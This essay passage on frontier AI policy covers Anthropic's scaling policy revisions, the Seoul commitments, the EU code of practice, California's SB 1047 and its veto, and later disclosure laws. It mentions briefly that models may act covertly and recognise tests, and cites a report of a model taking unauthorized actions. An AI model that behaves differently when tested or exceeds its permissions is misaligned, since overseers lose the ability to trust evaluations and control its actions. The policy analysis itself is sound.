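The fourth step is to list safeguards. Before training a model at the stricter level, Anthropic would make its security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model's weights and even states could not do so cheaply. Before anyone used the model, leading experts would have to spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from it, and fail. Anthropic would also keep records of use for at least 30 days.

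Anthropic's policy also has to cover what happens if the safeguards are not ready. The company would pause training and check whether the warning was a false alarm. If it was, Anthropic would write better tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put the security measures for it in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

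This was much more definite than what Altman or Marcus told the Senate. It also described what a developer has to achieve before going ahead, which the Center for AI Policy's bill failed to do seven months later. But the policy covered only one company, which judged its own compliance. An employee reported to the board every quarter, the board could change the policy, and there was no penalty for a breach.

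Anthropic also left the higher levels undefined, but promised to define each one before training models at the level below. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". A legislature could write a law the same way, but it would have to specify who defines the next level and what developers may do if nobody has defined it.

### Seoul and the European code

Before hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies. Anthropic wrote in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it would like every frontier developer to adopt a policy like its own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had broadly similar policies.

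At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 it would publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and what it would do to stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold.

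Each signatory could choose its own thresholds, so a company could set them extremely high and keep the promise without changing anything. The commitments also created no inspector or penalty. They made the structure of Anthropic's policy an international norm but left out the specific levels, which had been the hard part.

The European Union gave that structure a legal basis. Under the AI Act, companies whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. This includes evaluating the models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in Reuel et al.). The Act leaves details such as the tests, the unacceptable results and the safeguards to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025.

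A company that signs the code's chapter on safety divides each systemic risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do. It decides in advance which level of risk is acceptable, tests the model, and does not go ahead if the risk exceeds that level. It must also send its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The process is recognisably an if-then commitment, though the company still sets the tiers.

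The drafters narrowed the code. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. Under the final version, companies must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The drafters dropped discrimination from the compulsory list, which was a defeat for the ethics camp. They kept automated AI research only as a capability to consider when looking for other risks.

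The drafters kept the requirements for independent outside evaluation and for reporting serious incidents. However, a company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The public disclosure requirement is weaker, since a company has to publish a summary of its framework only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

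By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer signed at first.

Meta must comply with the AI Act even though it refused to sign the code of practice. Signatories can cite the code as evidence that they comply, while other companies must show the Commission this in another way. The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, so a breach of the code matters mainly as evidence that a company has breached the Act.

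The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months after enforcement became possible, it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will read the code, or whether it will reject a framework because a company set its tiers too high.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Legislators in California and New York could require developers to publish a framework because several developers already had one.

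### Duties without methods

A duty to use "state of the art" tests appeals to drafters because it never goes out of date, but a company can comply fully and still miss a danger that the best available test cannot detect.

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues found gaps in safeguards as well as in tests. Self-destructing models were not ready for use, and neither were watermarks for tracing leaked models, which the Future of Life Institute had wanted governments to require. Methods for training a model to follow chosen values did not always work, and users could get around them.

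Some of these gaps have since narrowed. To meet its own stricter standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 and reports that it could do so at reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026). A regulator could now require something similar and point to a working example. The if-then commitment helped by giving the company a reason to have the classifiers ready.

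Evaluation has gone less well. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than making one. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes.

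In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin in its 2023 policy, and that its methods could not predict that margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The margin was one of the most precise parts of the policy, and a legislator could easily have copied it into a bill, which would have legally required every developer to calculate something that nobody knew how to calculate reliably.

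The same update replaced the fixed tests with a broader requirement for Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right when a test might miss something, but somebody then has to decide whether the case is good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties make the decision for the whole industry.

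More capable models are also harder to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists limitations including that models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers. RAND judged that the highest security level was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A law that required this level before training would in effect ban training until somebody achieved it. Some supporters of the law might want that, but others would think they had voted for better security.

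### The end of the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic argued that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. It repeated the familiar worry that a slowdown by careful developers helps careless ones, and added that a developer that stops can no longer do safety research on the latest models. It also blamed uncertain test results, which had made it hard to persuade others to act, and a political climate that favoured growth and competitiveness over safety.

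The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In it, the company promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Anthropic also still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will delay until it has done the same. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival has not contained that risk. Such races may well be the norm, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months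 apart".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. On this view, voluntary policies are a substitute for regulation. They reassure legislators while it would be easy to regulate, and companies rewrite them once they become burdensome.

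*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents company safety policies as the start of a "Race to the Top". It argues that good practice at one company attracts staff and customers, so other companies copy it, and that published risk analyses help society oversee the industry. A policy can then serve as a trial run for a law, because a company can discover that a rule does not work before a legislature imposes it on everyone.

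Much of the record fits both the view that company policies show lawmakers which rules are workable and the view that companies loosen the rules they set for themselves. Anthropic completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work, which is useful information for anyone drafting a testing law, but it was also changing a deadline it had missed. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It called the change minor, and it may have been, but no outsider could block it.

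By July 2026 Anthropic's safety policy was at version 3.4, its ninth version in less than three years. Frequent revision is sensible while the science is changing. Putting the policy in a statute would slow revisions and would usually give their opponents a chance to object.

Anthropic has continued to pause or delay some work without having promised to do so. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company briefly stopped some training and cybersecurity tests. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed in November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models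 more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

These delays count against the claim that a company will never give up time for safety in a race. But Anthropic chose when each delay began and can choose when it ends, so another company could not rely on them when deciding whether to slow down.

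Company safety policies seem to have been more useful for working out what rules should say than for getting companies to commit to them. Companies showed that some safeguards were affordable and that some tests were not good enough, but not that a developer will keep an expensive promise when its rivals have made none. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is also a reason to bind every developer by law.

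### A threshold met by expectation

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. In the February 2026 policy, a model would reach this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the productivity of researchers or the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the latter.

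The two readings of the threshold can give different results. Suppose half of a company's progress comes from its researchers' work and half from additional computing power. If AI doubles what the researchers achieve and the company buys computing power at the same rate as before, progress rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times its old pace. The company has met the threshold if it applies to the researchers' output, but is well short of it if it applies to overall progress.

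*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in the later version of its policy. That threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, provided AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. In August the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

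On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much it expected progress to speed up, or when.

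A statute might require a developer to stop training once AI has doubled the pace of its progress, until an inspector approves its safeguards. If the duty is based on one model's abilities, Anthropic could continue on 10 November. If it is based on the pace the company has already observed, the answer depends on whether 1.97 counts as 2, and nobody can measure the pace accurately enough to settle a 1.5% difference. If it is based on expected progress, Anthropic would have to stop.

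The date when the duty to get approval begins also matters. Suppose the law sets a fine of $1 million for each day of training without approval. If Anthropic crossed the threshold on 15 July and trained until it announced its finding on 10 November, it would owe $118 million. If the duty began with the announcement, it would owe nothing. Anthropic has admitted that it failed in the past to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, so even an honest company could unknowingly break a law that applies from the day the threshold is crossed.

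Counting a company's expectations is still reasonable, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But it gives companies a reason to forecast slow progress, or not to write their forecasts down. Outsiders could not check the forecasts in this case, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

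A law could address some of this by requiring developers to give their forecasts to a regulator in confidence and letting the regulator decide when a company has met the threshold. METR's access to the unredacted report suggests that confidential review is practical. The law could also set an earlier threshold that is easier to measure and has milder consequences. Anthropic's policy suggests that this may be sensible.

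The drafter would still have to decide what a company must do once it finds that a threshold has been met. Anthropic's 2023 procedure required it to pause training when a model came close to the next level, until safeguards were in place. Under the 2026 policy, meeting the research threshold calls for ambitious security projects, central records of AI development, closer study of the models' behaviour, and outside review, but not a halt. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

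## 2024: California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first detailed bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models to get through a US legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February. One of its three co-sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the group behind the one-sentence statement on extinction. The statement's signatories and their companies split over the bill. Hinton and Bengio campaigned for it. OpenAI and Google opposed it, and Anthropic at first refused to support it, then decided it would probably do more good than harm.

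### What the final text required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California State Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if the computing power cost more than $100 million. In June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) put the compute threshold at roughly ten times the compute of any existing model, so the bill would first have affected the next generation of models.

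The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

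Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer chose the tests and safeguards, but the protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed the protocol.

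Before using the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not go ahead if an "unreasonable risk" remained. This rule covered ordinary work by the company's own staff as well as public release, whereas a rule that mentioned only "release" could have left it unclear whether internal use counted.

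The shutdown requirement applied to training and to any copies the developer controlled. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the audit report. The developer would also have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify customers buying enough compute to train a covered model.

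The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. They protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who warned the state about a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered and nobody had broken a law.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations written by the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency would have to update the compute threshold by January 2027 and every year after that, but could not lower the $100 million floor.

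The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the maximum fines would be $20 million and then $60 million. Courts could also award damages or order a company to stop. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

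SB 1047 therefore had an answer to all seven questions a proposal must settle. Its answer on compliance was the least definite, because nobody could say in advance what result made a risk "unreasonable". The Center for AI Policy had left a similar gap in its permit scheme that spring, but SB 1047, unlike that scheme, did not require a company to wait for an official's approval.

### What the amendments cost

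The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a rather different version of the bill from March. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant ruling out, with a margin for error, that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that made this determination was exempt from most of the other duties, but had to certify it under penalty of perjury.

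In April the Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable". It is hard to rule out a capability in a model that doesn't exist yet. In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption and required every covered developer to write a protocol. Developers no longer had to rule out capabilities in advance, but they also lost an easy way to exempt harmless models.

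The March text also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, regardless of its training compute. The Senate committee asked who would decide which benchmarks to use for the comparison. By June legislators had dropped the clause and added the $100 million floor, which Wiener presented as protection for start-ups. These changes made the bill's scope much clearer, but it no longer covered efficient models that performed as well as the large ones.

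Many of the August amendments followed a letter in which Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it then stood. The company mainly objected that the state could sue over a poor protocol before anyone was harmed. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It doubted that officials with less experience would know which precautions worked. It wanted the state instead to make developers publish a protocol and tell the truth about it, then hold them liable if a flaw in it contributed to a catastrophe.

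Legislators weakened the bill's enforcement against violations that did no harm. Under the March text, a company that skipped every required test and released a covered model without incident could have been fined 10% of the model's development costs, excluding labour. Under the final text, it could be fined only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction. The change is a serious loss if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since a company may be unable to pay for the damage afterwards.

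The March text would also have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' certificates, write guidance and accredit auditors. Anthropic feared that the division's broad, vague mandate would make its decisions unpredictable. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Calvin for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains that other critics worried about the cost of another institution. Legislators removed the division from the bill and gave its most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency. Developers would now publish redacted protocols instead of sending full ones to the division. This would let the public see more but leave the state without a specialist office to read the documents.

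Legislators also changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", after critics pointed out that nobody can foresee everything a model might do. Reasonable care is the usual standard in American negligence law, and a developer can meet it even if its precautions fail. The change made the bill fairer to careful companies, but the bill no longer required evidence that the precautions would work.

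Some of the other August changes were smaller.

| Change | Objection | What the bill lost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty of perjury for false compliance statements | A safety law does not need new criminal penalties | A strong personal incentive for executives to check what they sign |
| Developers record specific tests before release, not before training | Testing methods change during a long training run | An early plan to compare with the tests actually run |
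| No compulsory public price lists for models and cloud computing | Prices have little to do with catastrophe | Some protection for small customers |
| Contractors can use the developer's internal reporting process | The duty fell on too many suppliers | Separate reporting processes at contractors |
| No explicit mention of deleting a model as a remedy | Deletion destroys a very expensive asset | A clear signal that a court might order it |

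The hardest drafting problem was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Under the June version of the bill, the original developer was responsible for a modified copy unless whoever modified it had used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety under that rule. It noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, whereas a leak suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many.

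In August legislators added a $10 million floor to protect people who adapt open models. Anyone who spent more than that modifying a model and passed the compute threshold became the responsible developer. But the final definition of the modified copies that remained the original developer's responsibility also mentions fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million. Read literally, neither definition includes a copy that somebody fine-tunes for $50,000 to remove its safeguards, which is the case that had worried the committee. A court might still have held the original developer responsible if its model had materially enabled the harm.

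The bill had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 before it reached that committee. The reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Eight more senators opposed the bill in the final vote than in the first, after legislators had removed many provisions that critics disliked.

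### Who could have been satisfied

Almost every opponent endorsed AI regulation in general. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" in a letter asking for a veto. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce saw "an important and appropriate role" for government. Even the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called Wiener's wish to protect Californians laudable, then argued that his bill would hinder innovation and investment.

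Some supporters would have gone further than the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that it required no licence, relied on companies' own risk assessments and did not make developers strictly liable. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to make the largest companies keep promises they had already made. Labour unions, Hollywood actors and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies also supported it. KQED reports that Elon Musk backed the bill after writing that it was "a tough call".

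Anthropic objected mostly to particular provisions, and its position changed as the text did. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill was halfway between the original and the version it wanted. It now thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It praised the protocols as flexible and thought it could afford to comply, but it still disliked the 72-hour reporting deadline, the checks on cloud customers and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before any harm.

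In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic described SB 1047 as requiring developers to adopt a protocol "whose details are up to them". A year later, when it endorsed Wiener's next bill, it was much harsher, writing of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" SB 1047.

Amending the bill could not have met OpenAI's objection. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them, because the risks concerned national security and because state laws might drive companies out of California. It accepted a role for states in matters such as deepfakes and biased hiring. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was mostly fair, although OpenAI did object to giving state bodies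 responsibility for weapons risks. It did not propose an amendment.

Wiener also pointed out that Altman had recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023, which would have been more intrusive than anything in SB 1047. Altman had asked for a federal agency, so opposing a state bill did not strictly contradict his recommendation. But Congress was not about to create that agency, so in practice OpenAI was rejecting a modest rule in favour of a stricter one that did not exist. By 2026 the company supported state laws while Congress did nothing, which suggests its objection to state action was not a fixed principle. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's stance at the time.

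Other opponents rejected any law that placed duties on developers based on what their models might do. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, thanked the bill's supporters for amending it in good faith but said no amendment could fix the bill's main problem, which was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". The Chamber of Progress had made the same argument in April. These groups might have accepted a law against specific misuses, such as using AI to attack a power station, but such attacks are already crimes.

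The California Chamber of Commerce is harder to classify. On 6 September, about two weeks after the last amendments, it was still complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability", even though the text by then required reasonable care, which is a test of culpability. The Chamber may have distrusted how courts would apply that standard.

#### Open models

Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, had signed the Seoul commitments in May. It was among the companies that criticised the bill, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Some academics objected too, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that the bill would harm open models and university research. Bengio (2024) answered in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers* that the bill was a measured first step. The R Street Institute, a free-market think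 tank, expected a gradual "phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

Part of this dispute concerned wording. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, feared that developers would need a "kill switch" for models that other businesses had built products on. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The June definition of a shutdown had listed "a covered model" without specifying who controlled it. The final text settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer".

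Supporters and opponents who agreed on what the bill meant could still disagree on whether it should pass. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop other people from removing its safeguards, so if the model could help cause mass casualties, there may be no way to publish it while taking reasonable care. Supporters thought the developer should then keep the model private. Opponents thought that the danger was speculative and that openness had real benefits.

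#### Members of Congress

In the letter that prompted Wiener's reply (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren wrote that she firmly supported AI governance. She objected that researchers had not yet developed the standards and evaluations the bill relied on, and that the bill addressed hypothetical catastrophes while largely ignoring discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Her objections reflect both the missing-methods explanation and the old quarrel between the safety and ethics camps.

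She also wrote that companies would have to "adhere" to guidance that did not exist. According to Anthropic's July letter, the text required them only to "consider" it. Wiener answered that if legislators waited for standards to be completely clear, they would never pass a law. He added that the legislature was handling deepfakes and discrimination in separate bills, and that about thirty AI bills of all kinds were still moving forward.

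After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again. They welcomed the public reporting, the whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster, but still asked the legislature to reject the bill. They thought the best way to prevent biological attacks was to control the physical materials, and noted that a model published in another state would reach California over the internet. Wiener had replied to a similar point that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so companies could not escape it just by moving away. His reply doesn't address models published by developers that do no business in the state.

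Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren and Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They objected that developers cannot "completely control what end users do with their products" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Former Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic, *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, 2024).

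After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the members, asking them to enact at the federal level the provisions they had praised (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

### Three questions, three majorities

Both sides claimed public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reports that 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The bill's sponsors later claimed 77% support. A poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against.

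The pollsters had described the bill in very different ways. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the first poll, described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The 77% figure came from a question about requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The Chamber described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups that failed to carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". It also said that some people expected companies to leave the state.

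Wording probably explains most of the 31-point gap in support between the first poll and the Chamber's, since few respondents would have known anything else about the bill, but the polls also differed in their samples and dates. The Chamber's question was more misleading, because a small start-up could not afford a model that cost $100 million to train. The simple question about testing was also biased, because hardly anyone opposes safety tests and it did not mention the cost or the effect on open models.

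The AI Policy Institute was not neutral either. It says on its website that it aims to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and its *Poll* reports that Californians preferred a strong version of the bill to Anthropic's changes. The polls are good evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety testing, but poor evidence of what voters thought about, for example, fining a company before its model has hurt anyone.

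### The veto

Newsom accepted only some of the opponents' arguments. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. Contrary to OpenAI's position, he also thought a state law might be justified if Congress failed to act.

Newsom's central argument was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He objected that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also argued that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.

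He was right that size and cost determined which models the bill covered, but coverage meant only that the developer had to test and take precautions. Whether a developer could release its model depended on the risk of critical harm, so a developer that had done the required work could sell a large, harmless model.

A developer might sell a model only as an email assistant even though it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A law based on use would probably treat email as low-risk and require very little of the developer. A thief who stole the weights, or a customer who got around the safeguards, could still use the model to make a weapon. SB 1047 would have required the developer to test for that ability and protect the model before either happened. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi similarly argues that a rule about permitted uses can't be enforced on users, let alone on the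 systems.

SB 1047 would not have covered a small program that a hospital uses to decide which patients to treat first, but a law based on how AI is used would. Newsom's argument is convincing for harms like this, which depend on the setting. But SB 1047 addressed other harms, and California could regulate both. Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper, quoted in Roll Call, counted 17 other AI bills that Newsom signed.

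The point about small models is stronger. President Biden's executive order had a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but SB 1047 did not, and no state agency could extend the bill to a model that cost less than $100 million. That was a good reason to add a clause for specialised models, but a weaker one for leaving the largest models unregulated as well, unless the law would have made people careless about the small ones. The veto message gives no evidence that it would have.

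A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made nearly the same criticism in the spring, calling the definition both too broad and too narrow. The bill still covered any model that performed as well as the largest ones then. Legislators later removed that clause for clarity, which left the bill more open to the complaint that it judged models by size.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action published Wiener's response to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). He complained that, in Newsom's view, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Those criticisms don't really contradict each other, because a bill that uses a poor proxy for risk can miss dangerous models and also restrict safe ones. Wiener's other complaint, that the governor's office had not offered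 these criticisms while legislators could still change the text, is more persuasive.

One of the co-sponsors blamed the technology industry's money and influence for the veto. Newsom's main argument resembled the industry's, but that does not show why he accepted it. Lofgren, who commended the veto, had argued at length that the bill rested on weak evidence, and Newsom also asked for a law based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of experts for advice.

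In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and applied its strictest duties to developers with high revenue, wherever people used their models. Either he had changed his mind about regulating by size, or he had objected less to the threshold than to what SB 1047 would have required of the companies above it.

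## 2025: laws that require disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics to advise California on frontier models. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release models that were too dangerous, but neither of these laws does so in its final form.

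### The California expert report

One of the three academics, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio, who had campaigned for SB 1047, commented on a draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that safety is a property of a model.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a principle of "trust but verify" without taking a position on any bill. Developers would disclose what they know about their models, and outsiders would have the means to check it. The report cites an index that scored major developers on openness in 2024. They averaged 31% for explaining how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use. With so little information, a government can't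 easily tell whether stricter rules are necessary.

They also recommended protecting whistleblowers, setting up a system for reporting harm, and giving legal protection to independent researchers, whom companies can ban for testing their models. They warned that disclosure is not enough, because a developer can disclose only what it knows. Some scholars fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents but change nothing else.

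Disclosure laws avoid the question of when a risk becomes "unreasonable", which SB 1047 left open. An official can check that a company has published a safety plan without knowing whether it is any good.

### Should evidence come first?

In his veto message, Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and Representative Lofgren had objected that SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical catastrophes. A serious argument for their position is that a rule written before anyone understands a danger may require the wrong precaution, as a law that copied Anthropic's sixfold safety margin would have done. Companies pay for the mistake immediately, and the law may be hard to repeal.

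Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect the risks that are hardest to document. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

Past harm is an especially poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.98^10, or about 82%. A government that waits for demonstrated harm would therefore probably do nothing for a decade, despite the danger. A decade without a catastrophe would also be expected if there were no danger, so it does little to show whether the danger is real.

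Bommasani and colleagues use the same two industries as examples, though they say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such forecasts speculative. If companies can withhold the evidence they hold, they may be able to delay a government that promises to wait for evidence for as long as they like.

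Bommasani and colleagues would count simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. They point out that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to know that it would do great damage. But forecasts about AI have weaker support. Physicists can predict an explosion from well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of when a model will escape its developer's control. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc". They report that experts reading the same evidence expect large-scale harm anywhere from months to decades away.

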